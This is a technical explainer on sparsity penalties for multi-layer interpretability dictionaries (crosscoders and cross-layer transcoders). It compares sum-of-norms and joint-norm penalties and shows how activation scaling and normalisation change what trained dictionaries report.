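# Sparsity penalties and fair evaluation for dictionaries spanning many layers

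## Dictionaries trained on one layer and on many

Sparse dictionary learning describes the activity inside a neural network as a combination of a few active parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, apply it mainly to large language models. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes long vectors of numbers called activations. The individual numbers rarely have a meaning that a person can name. A dictionary is a second, much simpler network that rebuilds an activation vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, with nearly all of the weights at zero. Each unit of the dictionary, called a latent, has an activation value and at least one direction. Researchers can often name a latent by reading the texts on which it is active.

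Early dictionaries for language models mostly covered one layer each. Newer designs cover many layers together, which could allow shorter descriptions, but how many layers a latent spans then depends partly on the designer's choice of training objective.

### The residual stream and superposition

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is a stack of layers with two main components in each. Attention moves information between tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token separately: it multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. Neither component overwrites earlier results. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the update as follows, leaving out normalisation:

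$$x_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = x_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $x_\ell$ is the input to that layer's MLP. $h_\ell$ is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all attention and MLP components through layer $\ell$, so the same concept turns up at many depths. For example, if the MLP at layer 5 adds a direction that marks the text as French, that direction is still in the sum at layer 6 and at layer 20 unless a later component cancels it.

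The numbers in these vectors are hard to interpret individually because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. As Shi, Li and colleagues explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), this overlap causes interference, since a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping feature that is active on the same input. If only a few features are active at a time, the interference stays rare and small. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to several concepts even when features do not outnumber neurons, and dictionary learning can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition. A feature, which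 the network itself represents, should therefore be distinguished from a latent, which is a unit of the dictionary. Evidence is needed to show whether the two correspond.

### A dictionary for one layer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reads the activation vector $h$ of one layer, computes a much longer vector $z$ of latent activations, and rebuilds $h$ from it:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

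In the simplest version $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Row $i$ of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when latent $i$ is active. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder vector, the direction that the latent contributes to the reconstruction in proportion to $z_i$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L = \|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

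averaged over a large body of text. The first term charges for error and the second for activity, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the rate of exchange between them.

The designer wants to limit the number of nonzero entries in $z$. But a small change in the weights almost never changes that number, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gradient descent can't reduce it directly. Designers instead penalize the sum of the activations, their L1 norm. This penalty can fall without any reduction in the number of active latents. For example, halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction and the number of active latents unchanged. Designers of SAEs typically prevent this by holding every decoder vector at length one. It is less obvious what to hold fixed when a latent has a separate decoder vector for each of several layers.

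### Two reasons to join layers

An SAE trained on layer 10 does not use activations from layer 11, so if a researcher trains one SAE per layer, a feature that persists in the residual stream needs a separate latent for each layer where it is present. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) give a hypothetical example in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic. Features 1 and 2 are present by layer $L$. The MLPs at layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them, say by a logical "and", into feature 3, and all three remain through layer $L+4$. Features 1 and 2 each occupy five layers and feature 3 occupies three, so per-layer SAEs need 13 latents. Most arrows in the causal graph connecting these latents show only that a feature at one layer causes the same feature at a later one. An ideal dictionary covering all five layers would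 need three latents, and its graph would mainly show features 1 and 2 producing feature 3.

The example is only a drawing, but the duplication it shows does occur in practice. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) built the starting weights for multi-layer dictionaries on Google's Gemma 3 models from trained single-layer dictionaries. Simply concatenating these produced latents on different layers that represented roughly the same concept. So for each latent they picked from an early layer, they removed the latents in later dictionaries whose encoder vectors best matched its decoder vector.

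Persistence makes per-layer latents redundant, but they can also be incomplete. Because all layers add to one sum, two neighbouring layers can act almost as parallel branches, and the network may then split a single computation between neurons in one MLP and neurons in the next. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition and think it quite natural in a model that has more layers than the computation has steps. A dictionary trained on either layer alone covers only part of such a feature, so the remedy is to fit both layers jointly, just as one would fit all the neurons of a single layer.

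The evidence for joint computation is weaker than the evidence for persistence. The Anthropic note reports latents whose decoder vectors grow and fade gradually over many layers. Joint computation would produce this pattern, but the note acknowledges that it would also appear if one layer produced a feature outright and the next amplified it. Some features also don't span many layers. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) distinguish global features, which several layers build jointly or which persist across many, from local features, which are tied to a narrow band of layers. They cite earlier work that traced specific facts to neurons at identifiable depths. A good multi-layer dictionary should therefore contain both wide and narrow latents, matching the features in the network.

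### Crosscoders and transcoders

The dictionary that Lindsey and colleagues built for this purpose is the crosscoder. Its basic form, the acausal crosscoder, sums encoder contributions from all the layers it covers into one shared activation per latent, and then rebuilds every layer with a decoder of its own:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,z + b^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}$$

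With a single layer, these equations reduce to those of the SAE. The training objective sums the squared errors over all layers and adds a sparsity penalty that weights each latent's activation by the lengths of its decoder vectors.

Separate decoders matter because a feature may change direction between layers. An earlier method by Yun and colleagues fitted one dictionary to all layers and counted a feature as the same if it kept the same direction, whereas a crosscoder counts it as the same if it is active on the same inputs. The difference is important in practice because most latents in Anthropic's crosscoder had decoder directions that drifted substantially across layers, even where the latent stayed strong, though they were far more stable than chance would predict.

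An acausal crosscoder can use layer 12 to determine what it writes at layer 3, although the network computes layer 3 first. That is harmless in a description and awkward in an account of causes. The weakly causal crosscoder removes the problem by assigning each latent to one layer. The latent reads that layer alone and writes to it and to all later ones:

$$z^{\ell} = \sigma(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,h_\ell + b^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h_\ell = \sum_{k\le \ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,z^{k} + b^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}$$

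Usage varies. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), for example, uses "causal crosscoder" only for dictionaries that generalise the transcoder by predicting later layers from earlier ones.

The transcoder answers another question. A dictionary on the residual stream describes what is present at some depth and leaves open how an MLP produced it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained dictionaries to predict an MLP's output $y_\ell$ from its input $x_\ell$, so that a sparse sum of latents takes the place of the MLP's own nonlinear computation. With one such dictionary for every layer, the result is a set of per-layer transcoders (PLTs):

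$$z^{\ell} = \sigma(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x_\ell + b^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y_\ell = W^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,z^{\ell} + b^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}$$

PLTs inherit the duplication of per-layer SAEs. A feature that first appears at one layer and goes on to influence later MLPs tends to receive a separate latent at each of them, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) notes. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained on an 18-layer model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, lets a latent contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one:

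$$z^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x_\ell), \qquad \hat y_\ell = \sum_{k\le\ell} W^{k\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,z^{k}$$

JumpReLU sets a latent to zero below a learned threshold and leaves it unchanged above. A CLT for a model with $L$ layers has $L$ encoder matrices and $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices. For a 36-layer model, that is 666 decoders, compared with 36 for a set of PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues used their CLTs to build a replacement model, a copy of the language model in which the CLT's reconstructions replace the MLP outputs.

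| Dictionary | One latent reads | The same latent writes to |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | The activations of one layer | The same activations |
| Acausal crosscoder | The activations of all covered layers | The activations of all covered layers |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | The activations of one layer | The activations of that layer and all later covered layers |
| PLT | The input of one MLP | The output of the same MLP |
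| CLT | The input of one MLP | The outputs of that MLP and all later ones |

The span of a latent can mean either the layers it reads from or the layers it writes to. A CLT latent always reads from one layer, however many it writes to. In an acausal crosscoder, both spans can be wide, but the equations don't require them to match. A latent may have long decoder vectors at every layer even though its activation comes almost entirely from one.

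### Error, sparsity and dead latents

The raw squared error of a reconstruction depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between layers. Researchers therefore usually report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). For a transcoder at layer $\ell$ it is

$$\mathrm{FVU}_\ell = \frac{\mathbb E\,\|y_\ell-\hat y_\ell\|_2^2}{\mathbb E\,\|y_\ell-\bar y_\ell\|_2^2}$$

where $\bar y_\ell$ is the mean output over the data. An SAE or crosscoder uses $h_\ell$ in place of $y_\ell$. Zero means perfect reconstruction, and one means that the dictionary does no better than a constant guess at the mean. Sparsity is measured by L0, the number of latents active on a token, averaged over tokens. For a collection of dictionaries, or one dictionary covering many layers, the sum over the whole collection is the global L0.

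In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with 36 layers, using 32,768 latents at each layer, or about 1.18 million in all. Their preferred version activates 360 of these on each token, roughly one in 3,300, and reaches an FVU of 27.07%. This is an unweighted average over layers, which can hide large differences between them. In a variant that fixed ten active latents at every layer, FVU was about 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and below 4% in the last.

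Some latents never or almost never activate. These dead latents contribute nothing, so a dictionary's nominal size can greatly overstate the number of latents it uses. Zhuo and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not activated over about the last 8.2 million tokens of training. By that measure, 3.2% of the latents in their preferred CLT were dead, against 41.2% in one trained with JumpReLU. Barez and colleagues suggest counting a latent as dead if it activates on fewer than 0.01% of inputs, and put the share in poorly tuned SAEs at 10–50%. Because the cut-offs differ, dead-latent percentages from separate papers are only loosely comparable.

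Reconstruction trades against sparsity because each additional active latent gives the decoder another direction with which to reduce the remaining error, so error tends to fall as L0 rises. The best reconstruction with no latents active is a constant. Thousands of active latents may give an excellent reconstruction, but a person can no longer take in the explanation. A training method therefore yields a curve of possible results, which McDougall and colleagues trace by training dictionaries of the same size at several target values of L0. If one dictionary has lower error and another has lower L0, those two numbers alone are not enough to tell which method is better.

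A dictionary's latents may still not be the network's features even if the dictionary has a favourable place on the curve. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, who generated data from 3,200 known directions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents on it. Two standard designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the true directions had a close match in the dictionary.

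### What the penalty counts

The number of active latents is unambiguous for a single layer, but over many layers it depends on how latents are counted. In the example with three features, on a token where all three are present, the per-layer SAEs have a global L0 of 13 and the ideal crosscoder has a global L0 of 3. But the three crosscoder latents write to five, five and three layers. Counting latent-layer pairs, so that a latent counts once for every layer it writes to, gives 13 for both.

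A sparsity penalty falls somewhere between counting latents and counting latent-layer pairs. If it mainly counts latents, one latent that covers five layers adds much less to the penalty than five latents that cover one each, so training favors merging the five regardless of how the network computes. If it counts latent-layer pairs, merging them doesn't reduce the penalty. The number of layers that a latent appears to occupy therefore depends partly on the penalty. The penalty also affects comparisons between dictionaries, because a common score is the training objective evaluated on fresh text. When Lindsey and colleagues first compared a crosscoder with per-layer SAEs on an 18-layer model, their evaluation loss was the squared error plus the same norm-weighted penalty used in training.

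## Writing the penalty: decoder norms summed over layers

Holding every decoder vector at length one prevents training from lowering an SAE's L1 penalty just by rescaling. The same rule works badly for a crosscoder because a latent whose decoder vectors all had length one would write equally strongly to every layer, so no latent could belong only to layers 5 to 8.

The alternative is to let the lengths vary and include them in the penalty. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe this change for single-layer SAEs, where the training objective becomes

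$$\mathcal L = \|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\,\|d_i\|_2$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$. If training multiplies the latent's encoder weights and bias by a positive number $c$ and divides $d_i$ by $c$, then $z_i$ becomes $c\,z_i$, because the activation function is a ReLU, and $\|d_i\|$ becomes $\|d_i\|/c$. Neither the reconstruction nor the penalty changes, so rescaling cannot lower the loss. The product $z_i\|d_i\|$ is the length of the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction, and Anthropic treats it as the latent's true activation. After training, Anthropic rescales each latent so that its decoder vector has length one, without changing any reconstruction. It did not test all its changes separately, but believed that this one mattered most.

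### The sum of decoder norms

A crosscoder latent has one activation and a separate decoder vector $d_i^\ell$ for each layer, so the designer has to combine several lengths into one weight. Lindsey and colleagues add them up. Their L1-of-norms penalty, before multiplication by $\lambda$, is

$$P_1 = \sum_i z_i \sum_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|_2 = \sum_\ell \Big( \sum_i z_i\, \|d_i^\ell\|_2 \Big)$$

The two sides contain the same terms in a different order. The expression in brackets is the norm-weighted penalty of an SAE at layer $\ell$ with activations $z$ and decoder vectors $d_i^\ell$. The crosscoder's penalty is therefore the sum of these SAE penalties over all layers.

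Under this penalty, a latent that spans $k$ layers, with activation $a$ and decoder norm $r$ at each layer, adds $akr$. Suppose we replace it with $k$ latents that share its encoder, each keeping the decoder vector for one layer. They are active on the same tokens with the same activation $a$, and together they give the same reconstruction. Each adds $ar$, so the total penalty is still $akr$, but the global L0 has risen from 1 to $k$.

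The number of latent-layer pairs has not changed either. Lindsey and colleagues describe their penalty as an L1 relaxation of that count, a substitute that gradient descent can reduce. Even for a single layer, such a substitute and the count are only loosely related. Anthropic reports cases in which training an SAE for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 term by less than 1% but reduced L0 by 30%.

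*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equality for crosscoders that compare two models. Such a crosscoder covers the same layer of a base model and its chat-tuned version, whereas a cross-layer crosscoder would cover two layers of one model. The equations are otherwise identical. One latent with decoder vectors in both models incurs exactly the same sparsity penalty as a pair of latents with the same activation and one decoder vector each.

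If one wide latent and several narrow ones incur the same penalty, the dictionary's limited size can determine which it learns. Merging four identical latents into one frees three places for other features. But limited size can also favor narrow latents, as another example from Minder and colleagues shows. Suppose a concept is usually active in both models at once, but sometimes in only one. A clear description would use three latents: one for the tokens where both models have the concept, and one for each model alone. Two latents, each covering all the occurrences in one model, achieve the same reconstruction and the same L1-of-norms penalty while taking up one place fewer. The same argument applies to two layers if a feature is present at both on most tokens and at only one on the rest.

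### The joint norm

The other obvious way to combine the lengths is to join all of a latent's decoder vectors end to end and take the length of the result. This gives the L2-of-norms penalty:

$$P_2 = \sum_i z_i \sqrt{\sum_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|_2^2}$$

It is the ordinary norm-weighted penalty for an SAE trained on the activations of all layers joined into one long vector. Minder and colleagues point out that their crosscoder has the same encoder and decoder equations as this stacked SAE. The two differ in the sparsity term.

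For a latent with equal decoder norms at $k$ layers, the L2-of-norms penalty grows with $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$. Suppose a latent has an activation of 3 and a decoder norm of 1 at each of four layers. The L1-of-norms penalty is the activation times the sum of the norms, or $3 \times 4 = 12$. The joint norm is $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$, so the L2-of-norms penalty is $3 \times 2 = 6$. Four single-layer latents that give the same reconstruction have a total penalty of 12 under both formulas, because the sum of norms equals the joint norm when a latent has only one nonzero decoder vector.

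| Latents giving the same reconstruction | L1-of-norms | L2-of-norms | Global L0 | Latent-layer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent on four layers | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Two latents on two layers each | 12 | 8.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Four latents on one layer each | 12 | 12 | 4 | 4 |

The L1-of-norms column follows the number of latent-layer pairs. The L2-of-norms column falls as latents merge, but more slowly than global L0. Merging four latents into one halves the L2-of-norms penalty and divides L0 by four.

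With unequal norms the discount is smaller. In general, for norms $r_1,\dots,r_k$,

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_\ell r_\ell^2}\;\le\;\textstyle\sum_\ell r_\ell\;\le\;\sqrt{k}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_\ell r_\ell^2}$$

The two penalties are equal for a latent confined to one layer and differ most for a latent spread evenly over all $k$ layers, where the sum of the norms is $\sqrt{k}$ times their joint length. For a latent with norms of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the sum is 2 and the joint length is about 1.17, a ratio of about 1.7.

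The L2-of-norms discount also grows with every layer added. If all norms are 1, extending a latent from one layer to two raises its joint norm by 0.41, going from three to four raises it by 0.27, and adding an eighteenth layer raises it by only 0.12. A separate latent at any of those layers would add 1.

The same choice arises in dictionaries that keep a fixed number of latents, because choosing which latents to keep requires a score to rank them. Zhuo and colleagues compute this score by multiplying each activation by the joint decoder norm, while Minder and colleagues multiply it by the sum of the decoder norms over layers.

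### Which norms can reach zero

The two penalties also differ in what happens to a decoder vector that is already short. Suppose that a latent has no decoder vector at layer $\ell$, and let $e_\ell$ be the part of that layer's activation that the dictionary has so far failed to reconstruct. Lengthening $d^\ell$ from zero, in the best direction, lowers the average squared error at a rate of $2\,\|\mathbb E[z\,e_\ell]\|$ per unit of length. Under L1-of-norms, the penalty term rises at the rate $\lambda\,\mathbb E[z]$, however short the vector is. The decoder vector therefore stays at zero whenever

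$$2\,\|\mathbb E[z\,e_\ell]\|_2 \;\le\; \lambda\,\mathbb E[z]$$

Under L2-of-norms, the rate is instead $\lambda\,\mathbb E[z]\; r_\ell/R$, where $r_\ell$ is the decoder norm at this layer and $R$ is the joint norm. If the latent writes to any other layer, $R$ is positive and the rate goes to zero along with $r_\ell$. The first small step away from zero then adds almost no penalty, so the decoder vector stays at zero only if $\mathbb E[z\,e_\ell]$ is exactly zero.

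Minder and colleagues make this point with a plot of both functions and their gradients for two norms. A simplified case gives actual numbers. Let a latent have an activation of 1 whenever it is active, let its directions already be correct, and let the underlying feature have strength $t_\ell$ at layer $\ell$. Only the decoder norms remain to be chosen. Minimizing the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the penalty gives

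$$r_\ell = \max\!\big(t_\ell - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\,0\big) \quad\text{under L1-of-norms,}\qquad r_\ell = \max\!\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{2\|t\|_2},\,0\Big)\,t_\ell \quad\text{under L2-of-norms}$$

With $\lambda = 0.4$ and a feature that fades over four layers, the solutions are:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the feature | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Decoder norm, L1-of-norms | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
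| Decoder norm, L2-of-norms | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

L1-of-norms subtracts the same amount at each layer, which makes the feature look more local than it is and removes it from layer 4. L2-of-norms multiplies every strength by the same factor, which preserves the feature's profile across layers. The difference is greater for a feature that is weak at every layer. If its strength is 0.15 at all four layers, L1-of-norms reduces every norm to zero, whereas L2-of-norms keeps a norm of 0.05 at each layer. This matters for cross-layer superposition, where several layers each hold a small part of one feature.

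Under L1-of-norms, a feature can be present in a layer even when its decoder norm there is zero. Minder and colleagues call this error complete shrinkage, and they found it in trained crosscoders as well as in theory. Under L2-of-norms, it is easier to make the opposite mistake of concluding that a feature is present when it is not, because even a slight correlation between a latent's activation and the remaining error at a distant layer gives the latent a nonzero decoder vector there. In practice the two penalties differ slightly less clearly, since gradient descent tends to leave a norm close to zero where the exact minimum would have zero, so researchers have to choose a cut-off.

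Statisticians met this distinction well before crosscoders existed. The lasso is a form of regression that penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and sets some coefficients exactly to zero. The group lasso sorts the coefficients into groups and penalizes the length of each group. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani observe in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso* (2010) that the group lasso can drop an entire group from the model but produces no sparsity within a group. *A Two-Stage Variable Selection Approach for Correlated High Dimensional Predictors* (2021) compares the group lasso's behavior within a group to ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting any of them to zero. *Estimation of a sparse group of sparse vectors* (2011) gives a closed-form solution for the simple problem of estimating several noisy vectors. This "shrink-or-kill" rule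 has the same form as the L2-of-norms solution above.

Apart from the weighting by activation, both crosscoder penalties are group lassos, but they group the decoder vectors differently. L1-of-norms treats each latent's decoder vector at each layer as a separate group, so it can remove a latent from layer 4 and keep it at layer 3. L2-of-norms puts all of a latent's decoder vectors into one group, so it can remove the whole latent but cannot remove it from just one layer.

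Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani proposed a compromise, the sparse group lasso, which adds the ordinary lasso penalty to the group penalty and gives each its own coefficient. The equivalent for a crosscoder would be $\lambda_1 P_1 + \lambda_2 P_2$. With $\lambda_1$ small but positive, wide latents would still get a reduced penalty, and weak decoder vectors would again have to clear a threshold. However, this adds a second coefficient to tune. Designers can also vary the penalty from latent to latent. In a later note in its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic reduced the penalty on a small set of designated shared latents.

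### The case for each penalty

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the L2 version might seem the natural choice, but give two reasons for preferring L1-of-norms. One is that its loss is comparable with that of per-layer SAEs. If we copy a trained SAE for every layer into a single crosscoder, so that each latent reads and writes only its original layer, the crosscoder has the same total squared error as the SAEs. Its L1-of-norms penalty is the sum of their penalties, so the total loss is also the same. Any further drop in loss must come from better reconstruction or smaller contributions from the latents, and merging duplicate latents does not lower the loss by itself.

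Under L2-of-norms, merging copied latents can lower the penalty without improving the reconstruction. For example, merging four that always have the same activation and norm halves their part of the penalty. The penalty would therefore favor a crosscoder that spreads latents over layers, and its lower loss would partly reflect how the penalty adds up norms. The SAEs can't get this reduction because each covers only one layer.

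But the losses are comparable only if both sides use the same coefficient $\lambda$ and normalize activations the same way. Losses with different values of $\lambda$ measure different trade-offs, and Anthropic warns against comparing them even between SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues therefore fixed the coefficient in their 18-layer comparison.

The other reason is that L1-of-norms brings out latents specific to one layer or one model. The evidence came from model comparison, where crosscoders with L1-of-norms contained a mix of shared and model-specific latents, while those with L2-of-norms tended to contain only shared ones. The threshold derived above would produce this pattern. It also weakens the argument somewhat, because a penalty that sets small norms to zero will produce latents that look specific whether or not the underlying features are. A latent that looks layer-specific under L1-of-norms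 therefore still needs a separate check.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that L2-of-norms gives a better trade-off between squared error and global L0 over all layers. This is plausible because global L0 counts a latent once however many layers it covers, and L2-of-norms comes closer to doing the same. They suggest that L2-of-norms may be preferable for users who do not need layer-specific latents or a loss comparable with that of SAEs. However, all the experiments in their note used L1-of-norms, so it has no side-by-side results showing how large the advantage is.

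### How activation scale changes the penalty

Both penalties depend on the units of the activations. If every activation becomes $s$ times as large, the matching reconstruction needs outputs $s$ times as large. Its squared error then grows by $s^2$, while the penalty grows only by $s$. Writing $E$ and $P$ for the original error and penalty, the new objective is

$$s^2E + \lambda s P = s^2\Big(E + \frac{\lambda}{s}\,P\Big)$$

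The factor in front doesn't change where the minimum is, so scaling the activations up by $s$ is equivalent to dividing the coefficient by $s$. This makes the dictionary denser.

Anthropic's results for a four-layer transformer show roughly how large this effect is. The team trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on residual stream activations scaled to a standard size. A sparsity coefficient of 10 produced an average L0 of 8.7 and a normalized squared error of 0.25, while a coefficient of 2 produced an L0 of 81.6 and an error of 0.10. If the activations were five times as large, the objective with a coefficient of 10 would have the same minimum as a coefficient of 2 has here, with about nine times as many active latents.

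For separate SAEs, differences in scale between layers are mainly a nuisance, because the researcher can tune each coefficient. A crosscoder has one coefficient for all its layers, so these differences affect which layers its latents appear to span. In the simplified example with $\lambda=0.4$, a feature of strength 0.15 falls below the threshold of 0.2 and gets no decoder vector. At a layer where all activations are four times as large, the same feature has strength 0.6 and gets a decoder norm of 0.4, two thirds of its strength. The latent then appears to belong only to the second layer, although the feature makes up the same share of the activation at both. Layers with large activations also dominate the sum of squared errors, so more of the dictionary's latents represent them.

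The usual remedy is to normalize the activations before training. For SAEs, Anthropic multiplies the whole dataset by a constant so that the average length of an activation vector is $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. The aim is for a given $\lambda$ to mean the same thing for transformers of different sizes. Lindsey and colleagues normalize each layer separately before training a crosscoder, so that every layer contributes comparably to the loss. Zhuo and colleagues scale both the inputs and the outputs of each layer to $\sqrt n$ for their CLTs. *ReSAE* (2026), a method that trains separate SAEs at several depths, divides each block of activations $r$ by

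$$\sigma = \sqrt{\mathbb E\big[\|r\|_2^2/n\big] + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This also gives lengths of around $\sqrt n$, but it averages the squared lengths, which makes it more sensitive to outliers. Suppose that 99 tokens have activations of length 1 and one token has an activation of length 100. The mean length is about 2, while the root mean square is about 10. Dividing by the root mean square leaves the 99 ordinary tokens five times smaller than dividing by the mean would, and so makes the penalty on them five times stronger relative to their error.

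Such outliers occur in language models, often at the first token of a text. Zhuo and colleagues discard tokens whose activation norm is more than 20 times the batch average, because these destabilize training. Almost all of the discarded tokens are first tokens. This rule would remove the 100-unit token in the example, which is at 50 times the average. In some of its crosscoder experiments, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead removes chosen components from the decoder and its bias after every training step, so that no latent can write along those directions.

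That paper also tests scaling a crosscoder's outputs with one shared scale and with a separate scale for each output. In both cases it computes FVU in the original activation units. It normalizes inputs differently from Anthropic, first subtracting the mean and then dividing by the root mean square length, which gives vectors of length about 1 instead of $\sqrt n$. With $n = 4{,}096$, the lengths differ by a factor of 64, so an L1 coefficient carried over unchanged from one convention to the other would have 64 times the effect, or 1/64 of it.

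Subtracting the mean before scaling also matters. If the average activation at some layer accounts for 90% of the mean squared length, scaling that layer to $\sqrt n$ without subtracting the mean leaves only a tenth of the squared length as variation for the latents to explain. At equal FVU, the layer then contributes a tenth as much squared error as a layer whose mean is near zero.

### Normalizing the error alone

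Another approach is to leave the activations as they are and sum the FVU of each layer or model instead of the squared error, so that large activations don't dominate the sum. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, do this for a dictionary trained jointly on four language models, whose activations differ in scale. They control sparsity by keeping a fixed number of latents, but they also give a version with the L1-of-norms penalty.

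In that version, normalizing the error does not remove the dependence on scale. FVU stays the same when the activations grow by $s$, but the decoder norms still grow by $s$, and the penalty grows with them. The objective becomes $\mathrm{FVU} + \lambda s P$, so the dependence has changed direction:

| Error term | Activations | Effective coefficient if activations grow by $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Original units | $\lambda/s$ |
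| FVU | Original units | $\lambda s$ |
| Squared error or FVU | Normalized before training | $\lambda$ |

Only normalizing activations before training makes the penalty coefficient independent of their scale. Wu and Che therefore advise fixing the scaling in advance, which also keeps decoder norms comparable within each model.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, report what happens when the scale of the outputs affects the loss only through the penalty. They trained transcoders on diffusion transformers, which generate an image by removing noise over several steps and, in the models studied, process image and text tokens in separate streams. Their main model, FLUX.1[schnell], had 32 transcoders, one for each stream in 16 blocks. The typical size of the MLP outputs varied about 13-fold across blocks, streams and steps, so with a plain squared error, losses would have differed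 by a factor of about 170 at equal reconstruction quality. They therefore divided each transcoder's error by the variance of its target. They also fixed every decoder vector at length one, so the activations carry the scale of the output, and penalized the sum of those activations.

Mazur and colleagues write that this normalization gives $\lambda$ the same meaning for all 32 transcoders. That holds for the error term, but a transcoder with larger outputs still has larger activations and a larger penalty. The problem became visible when they applied the same recipe, with the same coefficients, to two other image generators, FLUX.1[dev] and SD3.5-medium. The latents they examined had a median pre-activation (the value before the ReLU) of 21.8 on FLUX.1[dev] and 2.0 on SD3.5-medium. The image-stream transcoders came out as follows:

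| | FLUX.1[dev] | SD3.5-medium |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in each transcoder | 49,152 | 24,576 |
| Active latents per token | 137–584 | 867–2,986 |
| Share of latents active | 0.3–1.2% | 3.5–12.2% |
| FVU | 0.04–0.23 | 0.013–0.062 |

Mazur and colleagues attribute the much denser codes on SD3.5-medium to the unnormalized penalty, which penalizes smaller activations less, and they did not retune the coefficient. The direction of the effect fits the $\lambda s$ rule, whereas with a raw squared error, smaller activations would have made the codes sparser. The size of the effect is harder to estimate because the two generators also differ in architecture and width. The lower FVU on SD3.5-medium doesn't show that its transcoders are better, since they use many more latents per token.

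### Coefficients and starting norms

Published coefficients are hard to interpret without knowing the normalization used. Anthropic suggests a default of 5 for its SAEs, while Mazur and colleagues use $3\times10^{-4}$ for image streams and $5\times10^{-5}$ for text streams. Most of the gap comes from the units of the error term. When activations have length $\sqrt n$ and a mean near zero, the squared error is about $n$ times the FVU. For $n = 3{,}072$, the width of the FLUX models, a coefficient of 5 with squared error corresponds to about 0.0016 with FVU. A single coefficient may not work even within one model. In FLUX.1[schnell], using the same coefficient for both streams gave either dense activations in the image stream or high error in the text stream.

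The initial decoder norms also affect how the penalty works. Anthropic initializes its SAEs with decoder vectors in random directions, sets the encoder to the transpose of the decoder, and chooses a norm between 0.05 and 1. The team says it picks the norm in an unprincipled way and suggests 0.1 for most cases. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which uses L1-of-norms crosscoders to compare checkpoints from a language model's pretraining, initializes 16,384 latents at a norm of 0.08.

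Cross-layer crosscoders can be quite sensitive to the starting norm, and the form of the penalty suggests why. Let the starting norm be $\rho$ at each of $L$ layers, with independent random directions and activations of length $\sqrt n$. A latent's pre-activation is a sum of $L$ unrelated terms, each of typical size $\rho$, so its typical size is $\rho\sqrt L$. The latent's decoder norms sum to $L\rho$, so its starting penalty is proportional to $\rho^2 L^{1.5}$. Doubling $\rho$ quadruples the penalty, and going from one layer to 18 multiplies it by about 76, although there are only 18 times as many layers to reconstruct.

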